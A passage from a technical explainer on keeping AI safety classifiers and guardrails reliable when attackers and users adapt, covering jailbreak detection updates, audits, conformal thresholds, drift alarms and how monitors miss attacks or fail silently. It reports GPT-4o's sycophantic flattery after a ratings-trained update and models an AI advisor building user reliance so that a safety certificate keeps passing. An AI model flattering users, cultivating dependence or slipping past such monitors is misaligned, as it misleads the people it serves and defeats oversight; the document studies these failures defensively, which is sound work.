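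If a team can randomly assign both buyers and sellers, it can also apply the new version only to buyer-seller pairs in which both are in the treatment group. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and Liskovich, 2020) shows that this can reduce bias. This design wouldn't work for a filter that removes a listing for all buyers at once.

A switchback test instead switches the whole marketplace between versions at random times. Sellers then can't move to the other arm, but the effects of one version can carry over into the next period. Holtz and colleagues cite this carryover as a reason not to use switchbacks on Airbnb, where guests may return over days or weeks before booking. It would be worse for a phrase filter, because scammers remember which phrases it blocks. Switchbacks suit agents that respond quickly and remember little, such as those that reread an instruction file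 every half hour.

To measure slow responses, the team can keep a small share of markets entirely on the old version for months, which is called a long-term holdout. Users in those markets miss any improvement in protection. Opponents there also keep adapting to the old version, so after a year the holdout no longer shows how well that version worked at the start.

#### Shared training data

Two versions in an A/B test can also affect each other through the data they learn from. Suppose a new intrusion detector finds type B attacks and the team adds those labels to a common training set. The old detector learns from them too, so the difference between the two shrinks and the new detector looks less useful than it is. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

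The researchers found signs of this effect in a large recommender system that promoted recent content in some countries and not in others. Among countries without the promotion, users watched more recent content in those where their interests were closer to those of users who got the promotion. The old version had apparently learned from the new version's data. Among countries with the promotion, similarity made almost no difference. This correlation across countries doesn't prove the cause, but it fits the one-way benefit the researchers expected.

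Their rule is to measure the feedback loop within each version and break any loop between versions. The simplest way is to train each version only on data from its own arm. This creates a problem if having less data hurts one version more than the other, particularly when the arms differ in size. It helps to make the arms equal in size and leave the remaining users out of the comparison. For the intrusion detector, the team would keep a separate set of training labels for each version during the test and pool them afterward.

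### How much a platform can steer people

To ask how much a platform could change people's behaviour in total, and not just per unit of change in its model, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define

P = max over f of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of participants, z(u) is participant u's current data, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. Performative power P is the largest average change that any available action could cause. If the inspector now checks 50% of traffic, switching to no inspection or full inspection would change the attack rate by 15 percentage points, so P is at least 0.15. Testing a single action gives a lower bound on P.

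Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this for web search without help from the search companies. They gave 85 people a browser extension that, before each results page appeared, randomly left it alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. If someone repeated a search, the arrangement stayed the same. Over five months, the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

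Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it to second place, it received 24%, and in third place its share was 27 percentage points below normal. On searches with a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place together took away 66% of the top result's clicks. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, but the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a drop of two places in Britain.

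Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A ranking model trained on raw clicks would therefore tend to reinforce its existing order, as happened with lamp A. Google's order did contain some information, because its top result received more clicks in first place than its second or third result did there.

Measuring performative power can also help a team decide whether anticipating responses is worth the effort. Hardt and colleagues prove that when performative power is low, a model trained on current data is close to performatively optimal, provided the loss changes smoothly with the data. Experiments give only lower bounds on performative power, so a large measured effect is enough to establish that the platform has it, but the team may also measure a small effect because it tested the wrong action or stopped too early.

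The search experiment measured only the immediate response of people who click. No publisher would notice a change in 85 browsers, so none rewrote a page to regain first place. To measure how publishers respond, a search engine would have to change the ranking across a whole market and keep the change in place long enough for them to rewrite their pages.

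## Updating a safety classifier on traffic it has shaped

Once a team has measured how people respond to its classifier, it can plan an update. An update has six steps: finding failures, labeling them, building a training set, retraining, checking that the new version keeps the old one's abilities, and releasing it. The version in use affects the data at every step. In the first step, for example, staff can easily find what it blocks but not what it misses.

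*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated update cycle at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Sangfor's guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that screens conversations between its customers' LLMs and their users. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated it with a group of LLM agents called SESG. Over two months, SESG successfully taught the guardrail about 14 of the 15 new threats the company needed it to cover. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

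### Finding failures

People who lose something when a classifier blocks them may complain, but an attacker whose message gets through won't. Sangfor's security staff therefore look for new jailbreaks in customer feedback, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. New kinds of harmful content are harder to find because the wording is ordinary. According to Ming and colleagues, the staff learn about them mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guardrail was allowing requests for help with gambling.

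SESG also searches for harmful content that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation x into an embedding φ(x), a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The sum is over the ten training examples x′ closest to x, so a conversation unlike anything in the training data scores high. SESG keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores and groups similar ones into clusters. When a cluster reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change or noise.

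This score measures distance from the training data, not error. A scam worded like an honest listing can be close to the training examples and still get past the classifier. Each update also adds examples of the latest attack, so later variants look familiar even if they evade the updated classifier. An attacker who words every message differently may never produce a cluster of 30.

### Auditing what the classifier allowed

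A random audit of unflagged traffic can find failures that no report or score identified, but it has to be large when attacks are rare. Suppose a guardrail allows 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. If a random sample contains k attacks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimate. To estimate the number of missed attacks to within 20%, the team needs about 96 attacks in its sample, so it has to label about 96,000 messages.

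A sample of 3,000 would contain about three attacks. If it contained none, the team could be 95% confident only that the rate of missed attacks was below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which could still mean about 1,000 a day. Meta has the same problem when it measures how often people see rule-breaking posts, and for the rarest violations it can give only an upper limit.

A team can label fewer messages by sampling suspicious ones more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day at Pinterest. The system favours content with many views and a high risk score from existing safety models, then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. The risk score affects which items the system checks but is never used as a label.

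Suppose 800 of the 1,000 missed attacks are among the 50,000 allowed messages with the highest risk scores. The team labels 5,000 of those messages and 5,000 of the other 950,000. It should find about 80 attacks in the first sample, each representing 10 missed attacks, and about one in the second, representing 190. The estimate is still about 1,000, but the margin of error is ±420 instead of the ±620 that a simple random sample of 10,000 would give.

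Suppose attackers learn to get low scores, so that all 1,000 attacks are in the second group. The estimate remains correct on average, but the margin grows to about ±850, wider than with simple random sampling. Dobi and colleagues also note that changes in the score can widen the interval without biasing the estimate. A team that expects attackers to adapt should therefore use a good part of its labels on low-scoring messages.

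Mistakes by the labeller matter too. If θ is the true rate of violations, r the share of violations the labeller recognises and f the share of harmless items it wrongly labels as violations, the audit will measure

rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of items are violations (θ), and the labeller flags 90% of violations (r) and 0.1% of harmless items (f). The measured violation rate is then 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Without the false positives, it would be 0.09%. The team can correct the measured rate by subtracting f and dividing by r − f, but to estimate such a small f, people must check thousands of harmless items.

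Pinterest's audit uses an LLM to label content, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Staff compare the LLM's labels with human judgements before and after launch. The measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would be a poor substitute for the audit.

### Labelling without the old verdict

A labeller who sees the classifier's verdict may simply agree with it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber avoids this. Uber's guardrail uses written lists of allowed and forbidden requests to check whether a request falls within an agent's intended job. Uber mostly updates these lists rather than the underlying model, but its rules for handling data would also suit a team that retrains its model.

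When a message has no known label, a stronger LLM judges whether the guardrail should allow it. This judge receives the rules and the message but not the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

The second group matters because both models can make the same mistake. Suppose they agree on 9,800 of 10,000 messages and are both wrong on 98 of those. A reviewer who checked only the 200 disagreements would find none of these errors, but one who also checked 500 of the agreements would find about five, enough to show that the models share errors. For the same reason, Pal and colleagues don't treat the disagreement rate as an error rate.

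A cheaper approach is to let the classifier label its own training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes this for jailbreak detectors because human labels are costly. It also provides a benchmark of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023, but because the jailbreaks are recorded, the benchmark can't measure how attackers would adapt to the detector. Self-labelling also turns the classifier's confident mistakes into training data, as happened with the intrusion detector that learned to treat type B attacks as harmless.

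### Building the training set

SESG generates its own examples, about 4,000 per update, instead of relying on the guardrail's labels. For a new jailbreak, an LLM works out rewriting rules from at least 30 examples and applies them to plain requests that staff have already labelled. Disguising a request in classical Chinese, for example, doesn't change whether it is harmful, so the existing label still applies. For a new harmful topic, such as gambling, several LLMs write requests like the examples, plus harmless requests on the same topic. Without the harmless requests, the guardrail might learn to block every mention of gambling.

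SESG still uses the current guardrail to help choose which examples to keep. It runs every example through the guardrail eight times and counts an example as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. The guardrail tends to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat. The original version caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, but it wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests that used role-play.

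SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. Suppose the guardrail misses many attacks, so there are 1,200 hard harmful examples and 600 hard harmless ones. SESG adds 300 easy harmful examples (a quarter of the hard harmful count) and 300 easy harmless ones (half the hard harmless count). The guardrail still trains on more harmful examples than harmless ones, and the easy examples help it retain what it already does well.

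Ming and colleagues compared this mix with alternatives using F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of blocked cases that are harmful). A perfect classifier scores 100.

| Training examples | Gambling: number used | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number used | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| SESG's mix | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |
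| SESG's mix with the two easy shares swapped | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |

The mix did about as well as the full set, so its main benefit is needing fewer examples. Training only on the guardrail's mistakes did much worse.

These scores come from test sets with far more harmful cases than most live traffic. The published error rates for gambling imply that about 47% of the test cases were harmful. The updated guardrail caught 98.9% of the harmful cases and wrongly blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones. If only 100 of 10,000 live conversations about gambling were harmful, it would catch about 99 of them and block about 149 harmless conversations, so most of its blocks would be mistakes.

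Synthetic examples also inherit the weaknesses of the LLMs that write them. The one threat SESG couldn't handle used a language those LLMs were weak in. Starting each batch from new examples of the threat should reduce the risk of model collapse, but it can't supply examples of attacks nobody has found.

#### Keeping campaigns together and limiting each source

Real traffic has to be split carefully between training and testing. Suppose a scammer posts 1,000 slightly different copies of a listing, and the team randomly assigns 800 to training and 200 to testing. The filter can recognise the 200 because it trained on the other 800, so a high test score is weak evidence that it will handle the next scammer well. Uber keeps near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split. It also decides whether to accept a change using different examples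 from the ones that prompted it.

A prolific attacker can also dominate the training set. If one source supplies 600 of 1,000 examples, limiting it to 50 reduces its share from 60% to 11%. Uber sets such limits on examples from live traffic. The limits also make it harder for an attacker to mislead the classifier by flooding it with chosen messages, but only if the team can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

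### Retraining without forgetting

A model retrained only on recent traffic may forget an attack that has become rare, and attackers can then return to it. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation did this with their old words. SESG instead retrains from the same base model each time, on the examples kept from every update. Sangfor can discard a bad update without affecting the next one.

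SESG releases a new version if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data. If it is between 90 and 95, or if F1 on an earlier threat has fallen by more than five points, SESG runs a further stage of reinforcement learning. After a second failure, it refers the threat to staff.

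The allowance of five points applies to each update, because SESG compares a new version only with the one before. An ability that started at 98 could fall to 73 over five updates without breaking the rule. That didn't happen at Sangfor, where no earlier threat had lost more than 0.6 points by the sixth update. A team can prevent such a decline by also comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the best score so far.

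These tests used fixed collections of attacks, so they show that the guardrail still caught old attacks, not that it kept up as attackers changed them. The new versions also scored 92 to 97 on three published attacks not used in their training, which suggests that they learned more than the wording of Sangfor's examples. To find out whether attackers adapted, Sangfor would need to test the guardrail on new attacks of each type from the weeks after an update. A lower detection rate on these than on the original test cases would probably mean that attackers had found a way around it.

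The figure of 14 out of 15 has a similar limitation, because it includes only threats that people discovered and confirmed. If another 15 had gone unnoticed, SESG would have handled 14 of 30.

#### Repairing a layer around the classifier

A team may not need to retrain the whole classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds small models, called probes, that use the classifier's internal state to estimate whether a verdict is wrong. One probe checks "safe" verdicts and another checks "unsafe" ones. The system reverses a verdict if the probe estimates that it is more likely wrong than right.

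When a monitor raises an alarm, the team labels 300 recent cases and retrains the probes. It tests the new probes on a separate set of 300 cases and accepts them if, compared with before the traffic changed, recall has fallen by at most five percentage points and the share of harmless cases blocked has risen by at most five. If four attempts fail, the team has to fine-tune the classifier instead of just retraining the probes. Sandoval and Topcu simulated this process 100 times by adding one of ten categories of harmful content to recorded conversations. New probes passed in 79 of the simulations, and a typical simulation needed 600 labels.

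In 35 of the 79 cases described as repaired, the new probes caught no more harmful content than the old ones, so the old ones would also have met the recall limit. The test is also imprecise. If 50 of the 300 test cases are harmful and the true recall is 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points, more than the five-point tolerance. Sandoval and Topcu report standard errors of three to seven points, and found that one system that had failed the test passed on a set of 2,820 cases.

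A further experiment introduced several attack categories one after another. After each successful repair, the monitor treated traffic containing the latest attack as its new baseline. Two of the five sequences ended when a later category raised no alarm. Audits happened only after an alarm, so the team had no labels to show whether that category was doing harm. A regular random audit would have provided some labels.

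### When users prefer the worse version

The last step is release, where testing a model on the same signal it was trained to improve can mislead a team. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

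The update had done well in standard evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI suspects that the ratings and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. It doesn't know how much each change contributed.

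A moderation filter could go wrong in the same way GPT-4o did. People complain when a filter blocks their posts, but they don't report scams they fail to recognise. If a team trained the filter to reduce complaints and judged it by the number of complaints, the filter would block less and appear to improve. An independent audit would show whether more scams were getting through.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as deception or sycophancy even when A/B results look good. Uber first runs a new policy in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect, and then applies it to a limited share of traffic. Shadow mode can reveal errors on current messages, but not how senders will adapt to the policy, because its decisions don't affect them yet. The limited release is the first chance to observe that adaptation.

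After a team restores an old version, the logs still contain data from the withdrawn version, such as approving ratings for flattering replies. The team should mark these data so that it doesn't accidentally train the next version on them.

### How quickly to update

Updating faster helps less than it seems if the team is slow to notice failures. Suppose attackers need A days to get past each new version, the team needs D days to notice and U days to update, and the cycle then repeats. The share of time during which a known way past the classifier exists is

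(D + U) / (A + D + U)

If attackers take 10 days to find a new method (A), the team takes 9 days to notice it (D) and the update takes 10 days (U), the classifier is exposed 66% of the time. Cutting U to one day reduces exposure to 50%, and also cutting D to two days reduces it to 23%. But if the faster updates lead attackers to find a new method in five days, and D is still nine days, exposure rises to 67%. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours correspond to U, and the company has not published A or D.

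Fast updates also risk treating a harmless change as an attack, or an attack as normal behaviour. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a detector for groups of LLM agents that exchange messages, using a learning rate for attacks that is ten times the rate for normal behaviour. The researchers tested the detector over 100 rounds, first with stable traffic, then with changing attacks and changing normal behaviour, and finally with new types of attack. They compared it with two versions of INFA-GUARD, an existing detector, one frozen and one that updated everything at the same rate.

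| Detector | Successful attacks, stable traffic | Successful attacks, changing traffic | Successful attacks, new attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFA-GUARD, frozen | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| INFA-GUARD, one learning rate | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| OpenEvoShield, two learning rates | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

These figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text an agent reads. Updating helped considerably, even with a single learning rate. OpenEvoShield has several other components that INFA-GUARD lacks, so the difference between the last two rows can't be attributed to the learning rates alone.

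A fairer test gives OpenEvoShield itself a single rate. With that change, its false-positive rate was 7.2% instead of 4.2% in the second phase, and 8.5% instead of 4.8% in the third. The paper also describes a larger gap, with false positives below 4.2% for OpenEvoShield and at 18.3% for the updated INFA-GUARD. That comparison comes from a single case over seven rounds, in which agents received new tools just as an attack began.

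Slow learning may not explain the low false-positive rate. OpenEvoShield represents normal behaviour partly by an average, and each round moves that average a fraction α of the way towards the latest observation. At the usual α of 0.0001, the average would move only about 1% of the way to a new pattern in 100 rounds. Either other parts of the system account for most of the benefit or the published formula leaves something out.

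The experiment also gives the detector two advantages that a real team would not have. It provides the true label after every round, including for attacks the detector missed, and it introduces attacks on a fixed schedule. Zhang and colleagues do not test attackers who adapt to the detector, which they leave for future work. Such an attacker could change its behaviour in small steps, and if the detector accepted each step as normal, slow learning would only delay the shift.

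The evidence therefore favours updating different parts of a safety system at different speeds. A team can add an attack quickly once people have confirmed it, because the team then has real examples and a clear label. It should be slower to change what counts as normal, and should base those changes on audited traffic, since unflagged traffic includes the attacks that got through. A frozen model is a poor main defence against attackers who adapt, but a frozen copy run in shadow mode is useful for measurement. Because the copy stays fixed, any change in the share of messages it would block must come from a change in the traffic.

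## Alarms and guarantees when the distribution depends on the system

After an update, the team has to decide how suspicious a case must look before the classifier blocks it. Statistical methods can set this threshold with a proven error rate, but the standard proofs assume that the threshold does not affect later cases.

### A threshold from 99 past scams

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold that provably bounds the future error rate. Suppose a random audit of the marketplace finds 99 scams, and the filter gives each one a risk score between 0 and 1. The team wants to catch at least 90% of future scams. It ranks the 99 scores from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 0.75, as the threshold. The filter blocks every listing that scores 0.75 or more. When the next scam is ranked with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and the filter catches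 it if it takes one of the first 90.

With K past scores and an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". With only eight past scams, this formula asks for the ninth, so the filter would have to block everything to keep its promise. The 90% is also an average over all the samples the audit could have drawn. For a single sample of 99, the true catch rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%.

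The proof works for any model, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new scam could just as well have appeared anywhere among the old ones. A sample of scams that the old filter blocked would fail this requirement, because it contains no low scores. A random audit avoids that problem, but the new threshold can still break exchangeability by changing what scammers post. Suppose the old filter blocked listings that scored 0.9 or higher, and scams' scores ranged evenly from 0.725 to 0.975. When the filter starts blocking at 0.75, scammers reword their listings until the scores range evenly from 0.65 to 0.9. The filter then catches 60% of scams instead of the predicted 90%. The prediction was correct for scams posted under the old threshold, so a larger audit of those scams would not have helped.

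### Reweighting when the shift is known

The simplest repair applies when the team knows how the inputs will change. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design new ones. The training data influence which proteins the model makes predictions about next, a situation the researchers call feedback covariate shift.

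The method weights each past case by the probability of its input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If a kind of protein grows from 10% of cases to 30%, each past example of it counts three times. The threshold is the score at which the weighted share of past cases scoring at or below it reaches 90%. Because the new distribution depends on the training data, the full method recomputes the weights for each past case, leaving that case out and adding the new one with each label it might have.

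The method assumes that the engineer knows the new input distribution, that it contains no inputs that were impossible before, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If so, the predicted range contains the true value at least 90% of the time, for any model and any number of past cases. In a test on fluorescent proteins, with models trained on 96 to 384 of 8,192 variants, coverage stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. However, the ranges widened as the designs moved away from the training data, and many covered every brightness in the dataset. In a second test, on virus proteins, more than 17% of the ranges were infinite at the strongest setting.

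Scammers are a harder case than proteins because the team can only estimate what scammers will do, whereas the engineer chooses the new distribution. A protein's brightness also doesn't depend on who designed it, but wording that suggested honesty in March may suggest a scam in May because scammers have copied it.

Estimating the weights can fail without warning. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an approximate version of reweighting on four classifiers. For three of them, the estimator separated past messages from new ones perfectly and gave every past message the same minimum weight, so the correction had no effect. Compressing each message's embedding to 32 numbers raised the coverage of one classifier, Llama Guard, from 55.5% to 88.5% in one test, close to the 90% target. The past messages were all harmless and the new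 ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs and the guarantee did not apply.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighting to several rounds of change and shows that a valid version always exists in theory, though computing it may not be feasible. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead requires coverage to hold for every response in an assumed class. If the team believed scammers could lower their scores by at most 0.25, it could immediately move the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. The filter would then catch every scam in the example but also block honest listings unnecessarily.

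### Relaxing from a safe threshold

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, require only a limit on how fast the data can respond. Their method starts from a setting with no errors, such as sending every listing to human review, and then relaxes it in steps. Let λ be the level of caution, with λ = 1 meaning that people review everything. In each round, the team collects labelled cases under the current level λ_t and moves to the lowest λ that satisfies

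observed error at λ + c + τ(λ_t − λ) ≤ α

The margin c covers sampling error, and the term with τ covers the response to the change. Suppose α is 10%, c is 2% and τ is 0.5, and the first round of data shows 0.2 percentage points of missed scams for every 0.01 of caution given up. At λ = 0.89, the left side is 2.2% + 2% + 5.5% = 9.7%, which is allowed. At 0.88 it is 10.4%, which exceeds α. The team therefore moves to about 0.89, collects new data there and repeats the calculation. It stops when the next step would be very small.

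The proof assumes that the error changes continuously with λ and never rises as caution increases. It also assumes that τ is at least as large as γ, the most that the distribution of errors can move per unit of λ. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every level the team deploys keeps the true error at or below α on the data that level produces. The error at the final level is also within a chosen distance of α, so that level isn't needlessly cautious.

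The researchers simulated credit applicants who lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic approval. With 2,000 cases per round, an error limit of 30% and δ = 10%, the method stayed within the limit when τ was large enough. Larger values of τ meant smaller steps and more rounds. Some values of τ below 1.38, the researchers' upper estimate of γ, also worked, probably because the guarantee has to cover worse responses than the one simulated.

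A team has to estimate γ, and a test of two versions covers only the range between them. The method also assumes that each round's data reflect the full response to the current level. If scammers take weeks to adapt and the team moves on after a day, its measurements will be too optimistic. If there is too little data for the required precision, the method returns the starting level, so people would have to keep reviewing everything.

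### Recalibrating until the threshold covers its own data

A team without a safe starting point can set a threshold, observe the response and recalculate it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applies this approach to simulated vehicles that predict one another's paths. Each vehicle keeps a safety margin based on its past prediction errors. A wider margin changes how the vehicle drives and the others react, so the past errors no longer represent the new ones. The aim is to find a margin that covers the errors that occur while the vehicle is using it.

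The vehicle first drives without a margin and records its errors. It calculates a conformal margin from them, moves most of the way to that value, and drives again. This continues until the margin hardly changes. The same procedure works for the marketplace filter if 90% of scams score above 0.3 + 0.5t, where t is the current threshold:

| Threshold in use | Scams caught after the response | Threshold calculated from the new data |
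|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 60% | 0.675 |
| 0.675 | 75% | 0.638 |
| 0.638 | 82.5% | 0.619 |
| 0.619 | 86% | 0.609 |
| 0.600 | 90% | 0.600 |

The shortfall halves each time because lowering the threshold by 0.1 lowers the scams' scores by only 0.05. Binny and Dixit prove that the procedure converges to a stable point if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how far the data move per unit of change in the margin, and the second is how far the calculated margin moves per unit of change in the data. If scores instead fell by 0.12 for every 0.1 cut in the threshold, the threshold would keep falling until the filter blocked everything. Even when the procedure converges, the guarantee holds only at the end, whereas performative risk control limits the error at every step.

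In the vehicle experiments, a misdetection is a position outside the predicted region. The target misdetection rate was at most 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions.

| Vehicles | Method | Misdetections | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Calibrate once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
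| 2 | Recalibrate | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | Calibrate once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrate | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, it missed its target by 30 points. A team could not have predicted the direction of the error from the original data. Recalibration without retraining also narrowly missed the target with three vehicles. When the researchers ran that version past its stopping point, the margins began to move apart again, so a small final change is weak evidence that a system has settled.

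*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) quantifies how much coverage is lost when a model is only close to such an equilibrium. If the model is a distance d from equilibrium and the sensitivity is L, coverage falls short by an amount proportional to Ld, plus the usual sampling error. Feedback also increases the data a team needs to keep the shortfall below a chosen level.

### Why a certificate can keep passing

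Another kind of guarantee certifies a system once before release and then checks that each later step is small. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows how this can fail, using a mathematical model of an AI that only gives advice. Let w_t be the share of a person's choices that follow the advice. Each message can change it:

w_{t+1} = (1 − δ)w_t + η(1 − w_t)

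Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The certificate records w_0 at release, and a check then requires that no message shifts the person's behaviour by more than the current w_t. Every message passes, because advice followed in a share w_t of choices can't shift behaviour by more than w_t.

Suppose w_0 is 5%, every message has η = 0.01, and reliance doesn't fade. After 100 messages, w is 65%. The check still passes because its limit has also risen from 5% to 65%. Oberman proves that a certificate based on the starting value can't usefully bound the eventual loss of control unless it also includes how long the relationship lasts.

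A cap on w that the conversation can't change limits how much more control the person can lose, but it doesn't undo earlier steering. Regularly resetting the person's accumulated reliance can remove the advisor's incentive to build it. In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and adds 0.01 in each later round, with each round weighted 5% less than the one before. The discounted gains total 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so they exceed the initial loss only in the longer one. These results are purely theoretical, and the model omits people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

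Sangfor's rule for updates had the same weakness because it compared each version only with the one before. A drift alarm that compares today's traffic with last week's has it too. Comparing against a fixed reference would reveal the accumulated change but raise more false alarms, because harmless traffic also changes over time.

### What drift alarms detect

The detectors in Leong's study test for different kinds of change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the latest scores, such as the last 100, with a reference set. If 10% of reference scores and 40% of recent ones are above 0.5, the KS statistic is at least 0.3. Maximum mean discrepancy compares embeddings instead, so it can detect new content that gets the same scores as before. CUSUM adds up small deviations over time, so it suits weak but persistent changes. A betting test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that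 the scores have changed. If they haven't, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. That guarantee requires exact knowledge of normal traffic, which Leong had to estimate.

The main experiment used 800 simulated streams, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream had 500 harmless messages followed by 300 mostly harmful ones. In 86.8% of cases, the KS test raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 messages, detecting the change took about 40 messages on average. The test eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams, so all the failures were false alarms.

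Real attacks seldom replace nearly all the harmless traffic at once. In a simulation with a constant share of harmful messages, the KS test detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when that share was 20% or more. CUSUM reached the same detection rate at a 4% share, but took about 930 messages to detect the change. A 4% share is 40 times the rate in the earlier audit example, where one allowed message in 1,000 was an attack.

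#### The cost of false alarms

The KS test raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of streams, depending on the classifier. For DeBERTa, a small classifier that Leong fine-tuned, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic included a wider mix of sources, such as creative writing and code. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

If these rates applied to every 500 messages, a guardrail that handles 1,000,000 messages a day would raise 86 false alarms daily at first, 468 with the mixed traffic and 52 after recalibration. Even after recalibration, labelling 300 cases per alarm, as Sandoval and Topcu did, would require 15,600 labels a day.

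On mixed traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream in one run and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not explain the difference. A variant of the betting test kept false alarms at or below 1%. But when a fifth of the messages were harmful, it detected the change in only 13% of Llama Guard's streams, compared with 97% for the KS test.

#### When the alarm stays silent

An alarm based on a classifier's scores is least useful when an attack succeeds, because the harmful messages then have the same scores as harmless ones. Leong tested its own monitor on 22 messages that had fooled DeBERTa. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 streams.

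Software errors can also make a system look safe. Leong tested reasoning models as monitors and limited their output to 16 tokens (short pieces of text). In all 100 attempts, three models, including OpenAI's o3, used up the limit before giving a score. If the surrounding software treats an empty reply as a default score, the monitor appears to work but checks nothing. A team should count empty replies as failures.

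### When a second model disagrees

A second classifier can help detect attacks that the first one misses. An attacker who adjusts a message to get past one model may leave the other model's score unchanged, so a large gap between the two scores is suspicious. Of 49 attack messages that DeBERTa scored as safe, the gap with Llama Guard exposed 37 (75.5%). When Leong added random text of the same length to the same prompts, the gap triggered an alarm for only 12.2%, so odd text alone does not explain the result. Pairing DeBERTa with another small classifier, the best single partner, exposed 46 of the 49.

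Leong set the alarm threshold so that 5% of clean messages would exceed it. With 1,000,000 clean messages a day, that would produce 50,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read. The general-purpose model GPT-4o mini, tested under a different rule, flagged 83.7% of the 49 attacks and 0.7% of clean messages. At the same volume, it would produce 7,000 false alarms a day.

Agreement between the two models is not evidence of safety. The disagreement alarm detected only one of 50 cases in which both models classified the content as harmful. The first classifier can block those messages without the alarm, but the alarm is just as unlikely to fire when both models wrongly classify a message as safe.

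### Conformal evaluation in intrusion detection

Conformal evaluation uses past scores to judge whether a single prediction is trustworthy. Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FIRCE*, apply it to network traffic. If the detector calls a connection harmless, the system compares it with past connections of that class and calculates

p = (1 + number at least as unusual) / (number of past connections + 1)

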